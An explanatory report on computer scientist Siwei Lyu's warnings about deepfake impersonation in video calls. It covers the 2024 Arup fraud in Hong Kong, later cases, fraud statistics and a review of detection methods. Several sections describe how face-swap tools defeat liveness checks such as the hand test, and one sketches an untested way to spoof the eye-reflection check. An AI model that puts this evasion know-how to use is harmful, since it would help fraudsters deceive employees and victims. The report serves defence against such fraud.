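# Siwei Lyu on deepfake fraud and impersonation in video calls

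## The 2024 Hong Kong fraud and Lyu's expertise

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who develops methods for detecting faked images, audio and video. He often speaks publicly about how criminals use such fakes, including to impersonate people in video calls. In the best-known theft by fake video meeting, in Hong Kong in January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues.

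Lyu moved from China to the United States in 2001 to study for a doctorate with Hany Farid, a pioneer of media forensics, the field that examines whether images and recordings are genuine. In *Deepfakes and Double Takes* (2023), a podcast by the law firm Barclay Damon, he recalled that Photoshop was a novelty then and people were more curious about image editing than worried by it. After hearing Farid speak to new graduate students, Lyu decided that the harmful side was worth studying, and he wrote his thesis on it. He finished his doctorate at Dartmouth College in 2005, spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at New York University's Center for Neural Science, and taught at the University at Albany until 2020. He says the neuroscience helped him understand why people fall for manipulated media.

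The University at Buffalo's page *Siwei Lyu* lists him as a SUNY Distinguished Professor, director of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science and founding director of the UB Media Forensic Lab, with more than 270 refereed papers. He testified at a US House of Representatives hearing on online imposters in September 2019, according to another of the university's profiles, *Siwei Lyu, PhD*. He also developed the DeepFake-o-meter, an open platform for checking suspect media, according to Tech Policy Press' *Siwei Lyu*. He researches the media themselves rather than payment controls or fraud investigation, so his advice on those two subjects needs support from other sources.

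### Deepfakes, recorded and live

In the sense that matters for impersonation, a deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In the 2023 podcast, Lyu defined the term more broadly as any media that AI algorithms create or manipulate, including portraits of people who do not exist and news stories written by ChatGPT. He said he prefers "generative AI" because "deepfake" sounds negative and the same technology has good uses, such as making the speech of stroke patients clearer.

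A face swap replaces the face of the person on camera with someone else's while keeping the first person's movements. According to Jiang (2026) in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, the software aligns landmarks on the two faces, adjusts for their poses, and renders the texture of one face over the other person's head. Face puppetry animates a picture of the impersonated person with another person's expressions and head movements. Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate speech in that voice, which a fraudster can combine with either kind of video.

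A fraudster makes a pre-recorded deepfake before the call and plays it during the call. The recording cannot respond to anything, so an unexpected question may expose it. With a real-time deepfake, software alters the impostor's picture and voice during the call, so the impostor can answer questions.

### How the fraud unfolded

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’* that the message concerned a secret transaction. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee had doubts at first, but he put them aside and joined a group video call.

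The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* gives the fullest description of that call. The employee was invited to an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people, some of whom he recognised as finance staff from headquarters. He briefly introduced himself and had no other chance to take part. The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, told him to transfer funds, and ended the call abruptly.

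The fraudsters then sent further payment instructions by instant messaging, according to *LCQ9*, a written reply that Secretary for Security Tang Ping-keung gave to Hong Kong's legislature on 26 June 2024. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. The Standard reported that the fake finance chief also contacted other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls.

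The fraud came to light when the employee contacted head office in the UK. Police received a report on 29 January, according to an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press, and by then the money had gone. Accounts of the timing differ. According to Prakash, one week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiries, whereas The Standard described a week of transfers and another week before the fraud was discovered. The longer timeline fits better with a first message in mid-January and a police report on the 29th.

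Police described the case publicly on 4 February without naming the company. Arup confirmed on 17 May that it was the victim, and a spokesperson told Prakash that the criminals had used fake voices and images but had not compromised any internal systems. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The criminals did not need to break into Arup's network because they had deceived someone who could authorise the payments.

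In June 2024 Tang told the legislature that the investigation was still open. No arrest in the Arup case, recovery of the money or later official finding has come to public notice since. Several reports of arrests are easy to attach to the case by mistake:

- Scottish Legal News' *And finally… deep in it* mentioned six arrests in Hong Kong, but over "this type of deepfake scam" and not over this theft.
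- The 27 arrests in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, a reply of December 2024, belong to a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments.
- Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reported on a US prosecution with no known link to Arup.

### Whether the call was live

Police have said since their first briefing that the fraudsters played recordings into the meeting. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quoted acting senior superintendent Baron Chan on how he believed they had prepared the material. Many later accounts describe live deepfakes instead, including *The New Threat in Business Email Compromise Schemes* by Jonathan Rusch, a former US Justice Department fraud official, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a paper on verifying identity.

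| Account | Description of the call | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RTHK | Fraudster downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices | Police briefing |
| Hong Kong Free Press | Pre-recorded, with no dialogue or interaction | Police briefing, through AFP |
| Hong Kong Government | Pre-recorded, with "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster" | Written reply based on the police investigation |
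| Rusch | An example of "real-time deepfake video" | Newspaper reports |
| World Economic Forum | The employee had been "talking" to deepfakes | Introduction to the Greig interview |
| *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* | Several deepfakes in a "live business meeting" | Retelling of published accounts |

The police version is much better supported. It comes from the people who investigated, and it did not change between February and June 2024. It also explains the odd format of the meeting. A recording can leave a gap for someone to introduce himself, but it cannot answer questions, so the fraudsters would have had good reason to end the call quickly and continue by text, where they could reply.

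The accounts that describe the call as live offer no evidence of their own. Rusch was making a general point about how convincing video can be. The Forum's wording comes from an editor's introduction, and Greig does not say in the interview that the fakes answered anyone. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* also wrongly describes the victim as a bank manager.

Police have published no forensic analysis, and Chan said only how he believed the fraud was done. It is unclear which technique the fraudsters used. Chan spoke of real footage with false voices added, while China Daily (2024) described both faces superimposed on other footage and video synchronised with pre-recorded speech. The police finding covers only the group meeting. It is unknown whether the one-to-one calls with other staff were recorded or live.

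The security company Trend Micro reached the same conclusion as the police, but reasoned from the speed of deepfake tools. Its Chinese-language analysis, *深偽 (Deepfake) 詐騙了銀行 2,500 萬美元,接下來呢?*, pointed out that most tools of the time needed about 30 seconds to produce a clip of a few sentences, which made a live conversation unlikely. That reasoning suits programs that turn a script into a video of a speaker. It is weaker against face swaps, since Hong Kong police warned that cheap tools let scammers "swap faces" in real time, as the South China Morning Post's *Deepfake warning is a timely wake-up call* reported. Greig also made a real-time deepfake of himself after the fraud, which took about 45 minutes with open-source software, though he did not find it very convincing. A live fake was therefore possible in principle, and the case for a recording depends on what the police found.

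A second Hong Kong fraud followed the same pattern on 20 May 2024, three days after Arup confirmed its loss. According to Tang's reply to the legislature, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message, again from a supposed finance chief at a UK head office. In a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes, the "fake boss" then told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believed that the suspect had altered public videos with deepfake technology and played them into the meeting, which would mean that recorded material can sustain a call for about half an hour.

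Such reports were still rare. Police, who had kept separate figures since 2023, had recorded only three deepfake fraud cases by the end of May 2024. In the earliest, a syndicate used face-swapping software to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, with no meeting involved. Police arrested nine people. The identity-verification company Sumsub, by contrast, announced a tenfold rise in Hong Kong deepfake cases in the first quarter of 2024, and *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) repeated the figure. Sumsub sells protection against such fakes, and its figure is not a count of frauds reported to the police. The police count leaves out any fraud that a victim never reported or never recognised as a deepfake.

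### Why the employee believed it

The email alone had not convinced him, but Chen and Hu reported that his suspicions faded once he saw the finance chief and several colleagues on screen. CNN, as quoted by Dezeen, reported that the people in the meeting "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". The video call served as his check on the email, but the same criminals controlled both.

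The number of fake participants probably helped the fraud succeed. Chan told reporters that earlier scams had relied on one-to-one video calls, whereas this time everyone except the victim was fake. A finance chief's instructions look normal when a group of colleagues hears them without objecting, even if the colleagues say nothing.

The lack of conversation was easier to miss because an employee may expect only to listen when a senior executive speaks. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan of the police cybercrime bureau told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates are reluctant to interrupt them. They also claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders, so that nobody asks for clarification.

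Secrecy would have discouraged him from mentioning the payments to anyone outside the meeting, although no published account quotes him on this. The fraud came to light when he contacted head office, and a rule requiring him to do so before the first transfer might have prevented the loss. One case is not enough to determine which of these pressures mattered most.

Lyu has made no known public comment on the Arup fraud, though in March 2024, the month after the police briefing, he warned about impersonation in Zoom calls.

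## Lyu's warnings about live impersonation, 2023 to 2026

Lyu's warnings about video calls concern real-time deepfakes rather than recordings like the one the Hong Kong police described. Between 2023 and 2026, he came to see real-time deepfakes as a present danger and lost confidence that people could recognise them by eye.

### How a live face swap works

The impostor sits in front of an ordinary camera. In each frame, software tracks the impostor's face, generates the target's face with the same expression and head position, and blends it into the picture. A virtual camera, a program that the meeting software treats as a webcam, sends the finished frames to the call, so the other participants see only the altered picture.

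In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) described this arrangement in Zoom and noted that live tools could produce face swaps or face puppetry. The impostor does not have to break into the meeting service or tamper with the network. One public photo of the target and a consumer graphics card are enough, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). A virtual camera can also carry a recording, as *Virtual camera detection* (2025) explains, so evidence that a caller used one does not show that the fake was live.

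Live software has about a thirtieth of a second to process each frame of a call running at 30 frames a second. Firc and colleagues list the faults that remain in current tools. The face may flicker, show errors along the edge of the blended area, lose its likeness to the target when the head turns far to one side, or break up when something passes in front of it.

Low-resolution calls hide many of these faults. Meeting software compresses video to save bandwidth, which removes fine detail such as skin texture and faint seams. Guo and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for reflections in callers' eyes. They calculated that a large shape on a laptop screen, reflected in the eye of someone sitting 30 centimetres away, would cover only about 256 pixels in the camera's picture. The colours of the reflected shapes were hard to see in their Zoom recordings, and they suspected compression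 was the cause. Genuine video calls also blur, freeze and go out of sync with the sound, so a viewer who notices a fault can easily blame the connection.

### From growing immunity to spam filters

Guo, Wang and Lyu had already given the main warning in an October 2022 paper. They wrote that live deepfakes still had visible faults, but that improving technology would make it increasingly hard to tell a real person from a synthetic one on a call. They added that such frauds were starting to cause real damage, citing only one news story about "crypto crooks" impersonating someone on Zoom.

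Lyu was more hopeful about human judgement in the Barclay Damon podcast of June 2023. He compared deepfakes to a virus that catches the first people unprepared before the population builds up immunity. He expected people to get better at telling real from fake with help from researchers, governments and the media. He also thought people could still see many errors with the naked eye, and his favourite example was teeth, which often looked wrong in generated videos.

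He was more guarded about detection software. In his view, whether a detector can catch a fake depends on how much time, effort and computing power the faker uses. Someone with unlimited amounts of all three could remove every trace, and nobody could then expose the fake from the media alone. The algorithms of the time could catch fakes made with little effort. He also said that the makers of fakes read his papers to learn how to defeat his methods, and that investment in generative AI far exceeded investment in countermeasures. He spoke about fake portraits, cloned voices on the telephone and videos of public figures, but not about impostors in live meetings.

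The BBC quoted him on that subject in March 2024. According to the University at Buffalo's *Tackling deepfakes 'has turned into an arms race'* (2024), he said that "not far in the future" someone on a Zoom call might believe they were talking to him when "it might be a virtual version of me". He and his co-authors had already shown live face swaps running in Zoom 17 months earlier, so his remark makes more sense as a forecast that such doubles would become good enough to deceive people during a conversation.

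In an AFP report that appears to date from 2025, published in The Standard as *Tech firms fight to stem deepfake deluge*, Lyu predicted that "deepfakes will become like spam" and that detection algorithms would work like the spam filters in email programs, though he added, "We're not there yet." He still expected society to get the problem under control, but he now looked to software, rather than people, to spot the fakes.

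### The essay of December 2025

Lyu's fullest statement is an essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Fortune republished it on 27 December 2025 as *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, and his university republished it in January 2026 as *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*. Fortune's headline makes a stronger claim than the essay, in which Lyu writes that the situation "is likely to get worse in 2026".

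Lyu's main claim about the present is that deepfakes are now realistic enough to "reliably fool nonexpert viewers" in many everyday settings, including low-resolution video calls. *Prof. Siwei Lyu on the Future of Deepfakes*, a summary on his university's website, describes the fakes as often indistinguishable "even to trained observers". Lyu himself wrote only that they had become indistinguishable for ordinary people and, in some cases, for institutions.

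He gave three technical reasons. Newer video models keep a person's identity separate from their movements, so a face stays stable from one frame to the next, without the flicker and warping that forensic analysts used to look for. Voice cloning has crossed what he calls the "indistinguishable threshold", and a few seconds of audio are enough to produce a voice with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing. Consumer tools now let anyone describe an idea, have a chatbot write the script and get a finished video within minutes.

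The first and third reasons apply mainly to clips generated in advance. A live face swap has far less time to produce each frame, and Firc and colleagues still listed flicker among its faults in October 2026, ten months after the essay appeared. They also ran a detector on live swaps while the subjects sat still. It reached an AUC of 0.878, where AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The detector had not been trained on either of the two face-swap tools in the test. Only six people took part, in daylight and at a resolution of 1280 by 720, which is better than many real calls. The result suggests that live swaps still leave traces that software can detect, and it does not contradict Lyu's claim about ordinary viewers.

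The voice claim matters more for live fraud, because a convincing voice can make up for a poor picture. Lyu offered no listening test to support it. He wrote that some major retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, but he named neither the retailers nor a source, and the figure does not cover video.

Lyu expected "entire video-call participants to be synthesized in real time" in 2026. He also predicted interactive, AI-driven actors whose faces, voices and mannerisms would adapt instantly to a prompt, and scammers who would use "responsive avatars rather than fixed videos". In a face swap, a person still moves, listens and decides what to say, whereas AI would do all of that for a fully synthetic participant. A criminal group could then run many calls at once without a skilled impostor for each.

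He concluded that the main defence would shift from human judgement to provenance and forensic software. "Simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate," he wrote. In the podcast two and a half years earlier, he had recommended looking at teeth and expected people to get better at spotting fakes by eye.

### The February 2026 interview

In February 2026 Lyu told Scripps News that apps for impersonating someone in real time were already available on the internet. He named online interviews and meetings as settings for their use, and said that one image of a face might be enough to create a full animation of the person. He expected it to become standard practice to triple-check that an online contact is real. The interview appeared in WPTV's *As AI improves, real-time deepfakes pose growing risks*.

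He also said that the technology "has not reached the level that we truly have no way to tell", and suggested asking the caller to put a hand in front of their face, though he expected developers to overcome such tricks eventually. This is compatible with the essay, which is about what people notice when they only watch. A viewer who sees nothing wrong may still catch a fake by making the caller do something or by using software.

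Hany Farid, who supervised Lyu's doctorate, had become more pessimistic by July. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he no longer trusts his own eyes and that deepfakes are evading tools he built to detect them. Two leading specialists therefore no longer consider unaided inspection reliable, although neither reported a measured error rate.

### The forecast and the cases of 2026

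The best-documented fake meeting of 2026 took place in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force obtained footage of the call, which is rare in such cases, and described it in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

A businessman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the secretary to the cabinet, who invited him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. On Zoom he saw what appeared to be Wong, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a cabinet minister, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock, among others. The organisers introduced him as one of the private-sector participants. The supposed officials gave briefings on the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, and the fake Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. A scammer posing as a lawyer then contacted the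 victim separately and persuaded him to transfer money. Malay Mail (2026) put the loss at no less than S$4.9 million, or about US$3.8 million (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise*).

The police evidence points to a recording, although the personal thanks might suggest a live exchange. The speakers' lips did not match their words, and all the speech came through one account instead of from the separate participants. Police concluded that the scammers had laid false speech over pre-recorded video. Police also took a distorted background and a partly hidden Zoom logo as signs of AI manipulation. The scammers had invited the victim themselves, so they could have prepared the closing remarks in advance.

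The case therefore does not confirm Lyu's forecast of responsive avatars. It supports his doubts about human judgement, but for a different reason than he gave. Lyu worried about fakes without visible faults, while this victim believed a fake with faults that police could point to afterwards. The victim had come to listen to senior officials, much as the Arup employee had, and the request for money came later from a person who could answer questions.

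There is better evidence of live fakes in other kinds of fraud:

- **Hiring.** CybersecAsia described a job interview in which a security specialist named Rebholz felt "95% sure" that the applicant was a deepfake. The applicant answered his questions, often after repeating them, so the exchange was live. Rebholz let the interview continue because he was afraid of rejecting a real person who simply looked unusual on camera. Detection software later confirmed that the video was synthetic. He learned that the applicant probably belonged to a North Korean-linked network that places fake IT workers in companies.
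- **Romance and investment scams.** According to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal*, criminal compounds recruit charming people to appear on video calls with victims, while software changes their looks to match an invented character. Malwarebytes sells security software, but its account includes the compounds' own recruitment advertisements.

Both are live, but neither involves a criminal posing as a colleague to obtain a company payment. The compounds' recruitment also counts against the boldest part of the forecast, since a group with a convincing AI actor would have little need to hire people for their social skills. Criminals have clearly adopted live face alteration, but none of these cases shows a participant whom AI generated and controlled throughout.

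### What the fraud figures measure

Lyu's essay cites an estimate by DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm, that the number of deepfakes online rose from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". That growth rate is inconsistent with the totals. A sixteenfold increase over two years is fourfold a year at a steady pace, or annual growth of 300%. Growth of 900% a year would multiply the number by ten each year, producing 50 million deepfakes by 2025.

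Even with the correct rate, the estimate is weak evidence about fraud because it comes from a company that sells security services and counts deepfakes of every kind. WPTV's report on the February interview has a similar weakness. It cites a rise of more than 700% in face-swap deepfakes in 2023 and one attempted deepfake fraud every five minutes in 2024. Both figures come from identity-security firms, not from Lyu, and the second includes failed attempts.

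The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) draws on complaints from the public to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. As KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted, it is the first edition to give losses from AI-related scams, so there is no earlier total to compare with. It records 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the losses that people reported that year. These are the categories with the largest losses:

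| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million |

The full breakdown adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, so shares of the total are approximate.

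None of the FBI's categories specifically covers video calls. A fake finance chief who orders a transfer would normally fall under business email compromise, which despite its name includes fraud through phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. The $30.3 million in that category also includes losses from chatbot-written emails and payment requests in a cloned voice. Some of the investment losses may involve video calls too, since the FBI mentions fake endorsements in them, but it gives no separate amount and doesn't say whether any of the fakes were live.

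The label "AI Related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. Some complainants may wrongly suspect AI, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved, so the total could be too high or too low. It is evidence that people associate large losses with AI, but it does not measure how much criminals took through fake video meetings.

The business figure is also so small that one theft can change it greatly. It was about 1% of business email compromise losses in 2025, and Arup's loss the year before equaled more than four-fifths of that amount. A year without a theft that large would look safe in these statistics, even if the technique had become easier to use.

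## Checking the caller during the call

The hand test Lyu suggested in WPTV's February 2026 report is a request made during the call that a real person can easily follow but that may expose a deepfake. He cautioned that developers would eventually defeat the test.

### Covering the face

Face-swap software works best with a clear view of a face looking at the camera. It positions the false face using landmarks, points on features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A hand in front of the face hides some of these landmarks, and the software must also work out which pixels belong to the hand and generate a face that is only partly visible. Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) explain in *GOTCHA* that each component of the software handles a limited range of conditions, so an unusual view can make one fail and leave visible errors.

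Advice differs on how quickly the caller should move. *Deepfake*, a guide from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), recommends covering the face slowly, because the software may stop recognising a face and reveal the real one. Mittal and colleagues note that a hand moving quickly can overload the software and cause lag or dropped frames. Lag is harder to interpret, since a poor connection can also cause it.

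Mittal and colleagues recorded 47 people performing eight challenges, including hand and head movements, and produced 56,247 short real and fake videos. Human judges separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.801 for an automated score. People can therefore see much of the damage such challenges do to a fake video, at least with the older face-swap tools in that study.

The 2026 experiment by Firc and colleagues used newer tools and also tested callers who had to move. In 108 live sessions, 36 with genuine faces and 72 with face swaps, software gave the participants random tasks. These are the detector's AUCs for each kind of task:

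| Task | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined tasks, such as covering the mouth while turning | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With FaceFusion, the detector did worse when the caller covered part of their face than when they sat still. This was the only difference from sitting still whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. FaceFusion ran with an option that leaves objects in front of the face out of the swap, so the real hand stays visible. That probably explains the result, but Firc and colleagues did not repeat the test with the option turned off. The scores come from software, so they do not show how often an employee would notice something wrong.

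A reporter's test in May 2026 gives more direct evidence about human viewers. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a Microsoft Teams call with someone using Haotian AI, a face-swap program marketed to scammers. The person appeared with the reporter's face and pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the illusion. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* reports that the seller advertises that the program can pass the hand test Hong Kong police recommended.

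The test still catches some impostors. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* describes a scammer whose disguise failed when the other person asked the scammer to hold three fingers in front of the face. The security company Huntress recommends teaching the test to finance staff, but warns in *Deepfake vs. the Three-Finger Test* that it may not work forever. Lyu's caveat had already come true for at least one commercial program by May 2026, so a picture that stays clean when a hand passes in front of the face is now weak evidence that a caller is genuine.

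### Turning sideways

An older check is to have the caller turn their head until their face is in full profile. The deepfake company Metaphysic demonstrated it in August 2022, using DeepFaceLive to make a volunteer look like various celebrities. The Next Web's *Want to spot a deepfake video caller?* (2022) reported that most of the fakes looked impressive from the front but became distorted at 90 degrees.

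A profile hides about half of the facial landmarks, and the software may place a missing eye on unrelated pixels. Most people also have few photographs of themselves in profile, so there is little material for training a model. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reported a preliminary experiment in which a live fake ran at 35 frames a second with negligible distortion as long as the face stayed frontal.

The 2026 results for head movement are better than those for the hand test, but they do not settle whether the sideways turn still works. Turning or leaning raised the AUC for both tools Firc and colleagues tested, though the confidence intervals were also consistent with no improvement. Their tasks did not necessarily require a full profile. Khambholia reported in *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* that a deepfake passed a check with guided head movements,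 although the company behind the test, Reality Defender, sells detection software.

Varying what the caller is asked to do may help more than repeating one gesture. Yisroel Mirsky, who heads the Offensive AI Lab at Ben-Gurion University, told Kahn (2022), in *Business execs are facing a new threat*, that software trained to handle a pencil passing in front of a face would probably still fail with a mug. He also thought attackers probably would not have prepared for several different challenges. FaceFusion's option weakens the first argument because it is designed to preserve foreground objects without separate training for each one.

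For a high-value payment, asking the caller to make a full turn and then do something unexpected is a more demanding test than asking for either alone. Mirsky and Hany Farid both recommended such challenges for high-stakes calls but warned that deepfakes might become able to pass any of them.

### Looking for a reflection in the eye

Guo, Wang and Lyu developed a check that uses active probing instead of gestures. In active probing, software shows a known pattern or light and looks for its effect on the caller's face or eyes. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects the screen, but a deepfake program that generates new eyes may leave that reflection out.

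Guo and colleagues published the conference version in 2023. The method works as follows:

1. The host briefly shows a simple, high-contrast shape on a white background through screen sharing.
2. Software captures an image of the caller's face and locates its landmarks.
3. It crops the eyes and isolates the iris, using an edge detector and a Hough transform, a standard technique for finding circles.
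4. It converts the iris image to two tones, since room light and differences between screen and camera make colours unreliable.
5. It makes copies of the original shape at several sizes and compares each with every part of the iris image.
6. It keeps the best match and flags the caller as a possible deepfake if the score is below a preset threshold.

The comparison uses normalized cross-correlation, which measures whether two images have light and dark areas in the same places. The 2022 preprint writes out the calculation, which in standard notation is:

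NCC(u, v) = Σ[I(x, y) − Ī][t(x − u, y − v) − t̄] / √(Σ[I(x, y) − Ī]² × Σ[t(x − u, y − v) − t̄]²)

Here I is the iris image, t is the copy of the pattern, and (u, v) is the position where the software places that copy. Ī is the average brightness of the part of the iris image under the copy, and t̄ is the average brightness of the copy. The sums run over all pixels (x, y) that the copy covers. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the amount of variation, a uniformly brighter or darker picture doesn't change the score. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated images score about 0.

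The reflection also has to be large enough to recognise. Guo and colleagues estimate the number of pixels it covers as:

N = (hrfM / (wd(d − f)))²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---:|
| h | Height of the pattern on the screen | 14.5 cm |
| r | Radius of the eyeball | 1.25 cm |
| f | Focal length of the webcam | 0.5 cm |
| M | Pixels in a vertical line of the camera sensor | 720 |
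| w | Height of the sensor | 0.45 cm |
| d | Distance from the eye to the screen and camera | 30 cm |

The formula comes from three steps. The reflection in the eye is about hr/d high. The lens projects it onto the sensor as an image hrf/(d(d − f)) high. Multiplying by M/w converts this height to pixels, and squaring the result gives the area of a square pattern.

With these values, the reflection is about 16.4 pixels high and covers about 268 pixels. The paper gives roughly 256, which is 16 squared. At 60 cm, the same formula gives a height of four pixels and an area of about 16. Doubling the distance removes about 94% of the pixels because the reflection in the eye shrinks and the camera is farther from it.

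Many people sit well over 30 cm from the camera. The participants in Firc and colleagues' experiment sat 50 to 70 cm from a camera with the same vertical resolution, and the formula gives 34 pixels at 50 cm and 9 at 70 cm. Even these figures are probably too high, because the standard equation for a convex mirror gives a reflection about half as tall as the paper assumes, which would leave about a quarter of the pixels.

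The experiments show that the method can work at close range. Guo and colleagues recorded two people in several environments, about 30 cm from the screen, using Zoom's default settings. They recovered the shapes from reflections in the real eyes. In deepfakes made from the recordings with Avatarify and DeepFaceLive, the eye reflections had almost no correlation with the pattern.

Two people are too few to show how often the method would reject a genuine caller. The paper also mentions a simulated dataset but gives no error rate for either dataset. The software needed four seconds to process one frame, although Guo and colleagues expected better code to make it faster. Their results support the idea behind the check, but not its use as a dependable control on payments.

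### Why the pattern must be unpredictable

An impostor who knows the pattern in advance could add its reflection to the fake eyes. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing patterns at random and making them more complex, for instance by showing the meeting's date and time as text.

That example has two weaknesses. Both sides know when the meeting takes place, so the text should also include something random. Letters would also be hard to read in a reflection 16 pixels high, let alone 4.

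Random patterns keep an impostor from preparing the reflections in advance, but the impostor still sees each pattern when it appears. Software could copy the pattern from the shared screen and draw it into the eyes after a short delay. Guo and colleagues did not test such an attack. To catch it, a detector would need to measure how quickly the reflection followed the pattern, which is impossible at one frame every four seconds.

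### Changing light and vibrating phones

Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, avoid the problem of tiny reflections in the cornea by using the whole face. Their software changes the light from the caller's screen and measures whether the face's appearance changes as expected. According to Choi, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, the method relies on changes in hue because webcams automatically adjust for brightness.

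Guo and colleagues argued for using the eye, pointing out that room light, room layout and makeup can interfere with light on the face. In their preprint, they varied a desk lamp's brightness up to 460 lumens and found little effect on the corneal method, but they had excluded outdoor light.

Choi and colleagues tried to use whatever the meeting was already showing instead of special patterns. Their system first needs about 30 minutes of video of each person watching a screen. In a test on four people, it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 58% for a baseline that always gave the same answer. The test simulated fakes by pairing genuine faces with the wrong screen content, so it did not measure performance against actual deepfakes. The method failed when a bright lamp was close to the face, and it could also reject a real employee who was looking at another window.

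A genuine caller using a skin-smoothing filter might also fail a light check. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) studied how someone in a meeting could use the light on other people's faces to infer what they were doing on their screens. Skin-smoothing filters greatly weakened that signal, as did a second changing light source. The study also raises a privacy concern, since facial reflections can reveal more than whether a caller is real.

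Xie and Luo (2024), in *Shaking the Fake*, describe a calling app that makes the caller's smartphone vibrate in a chosen pattern, which slightly blurs the real picture. A face swap does not reproduce the blur correctly, so the software looks for a mismatch between the face and the vibration pattern. In tests with 15 people, eight brands of phone and five deepfake programs, the method was more than 95.2% accurate and took less than five seconds.

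That is stronger evidence than two people in front of a laptop, but the method works only if the caller keeps still and uses a phone with a suitable camera, and if the app can control the phone's vibration. It would not help with a fake sent from a computer through a virtual camera.

These methods need software that most employees do not have. Farid suggested a simpler version to Kahn, in which the viewer asks the caller to shine a phone torch on their face from a different angle and checks whether the light moves across it. This check has no published error rate.

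### Checking a recording with the DeepFake-o-Meter

Passive detection means analyzing footage without interacting with the caller. Lyu's DeepFake-o-Meter gives the public access to passive detectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced it as an open-source platform in *DeepFake-o-meter* (2021). Users of the early version submitted a video file or link and received the results by email, according to *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (2022). *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (2024) describes a version with six detectors for images, six for video and five for audio.

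In spring 2026 Lyu called it "the only open-source free platform for ordinary users". That is doubtful, because his lab's 2024 comparison had marked another service, WeVerify, as open and free. The platform is still useful to someone who has saved a suspicious call and has not yet paid. However, users cannot question the caller through it, and a result that arrives after the transfer may be too late.

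Detectors often do worse on fakes unlike those in their training data. Xie and Luo cite a comparison of 14 detection methods in which accuracy on one large and varied dataset ranged from 67.44% to 90.3%. Fakes in real calls may also come from programs that none of those detectors was trained on.

The way someone records the call also affects how well detectors work. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested 15 detectors on videos filmed from computer screens with smartphones. The resulting moiré patterns, wavy lines caused by the screen's grid of pixels, reduced performance by 10.7% on average and by as much as 25.4%. An employee who wants to check a call should therefore record it with the meeting software, with any necessary permission, rather than film the screen.

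Some detectors analyse behaviour instead of image faults. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tracked where callers looked on the screen and reached 82.52% accuracy on two live deepfake techniques. Its data did not properly represent people with strabismus (misaligned eyes) or social differences that affect gaze, so the system could wrongly flag them as fakes.

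Biological clues can also become unreliable. Scimex's *The tell-tale heart* described research showing that deepfakes can now have a realistic heartbeat. The researchers suggested checking how blood flow varies across the face, which current fakes do not reproduce realistically.

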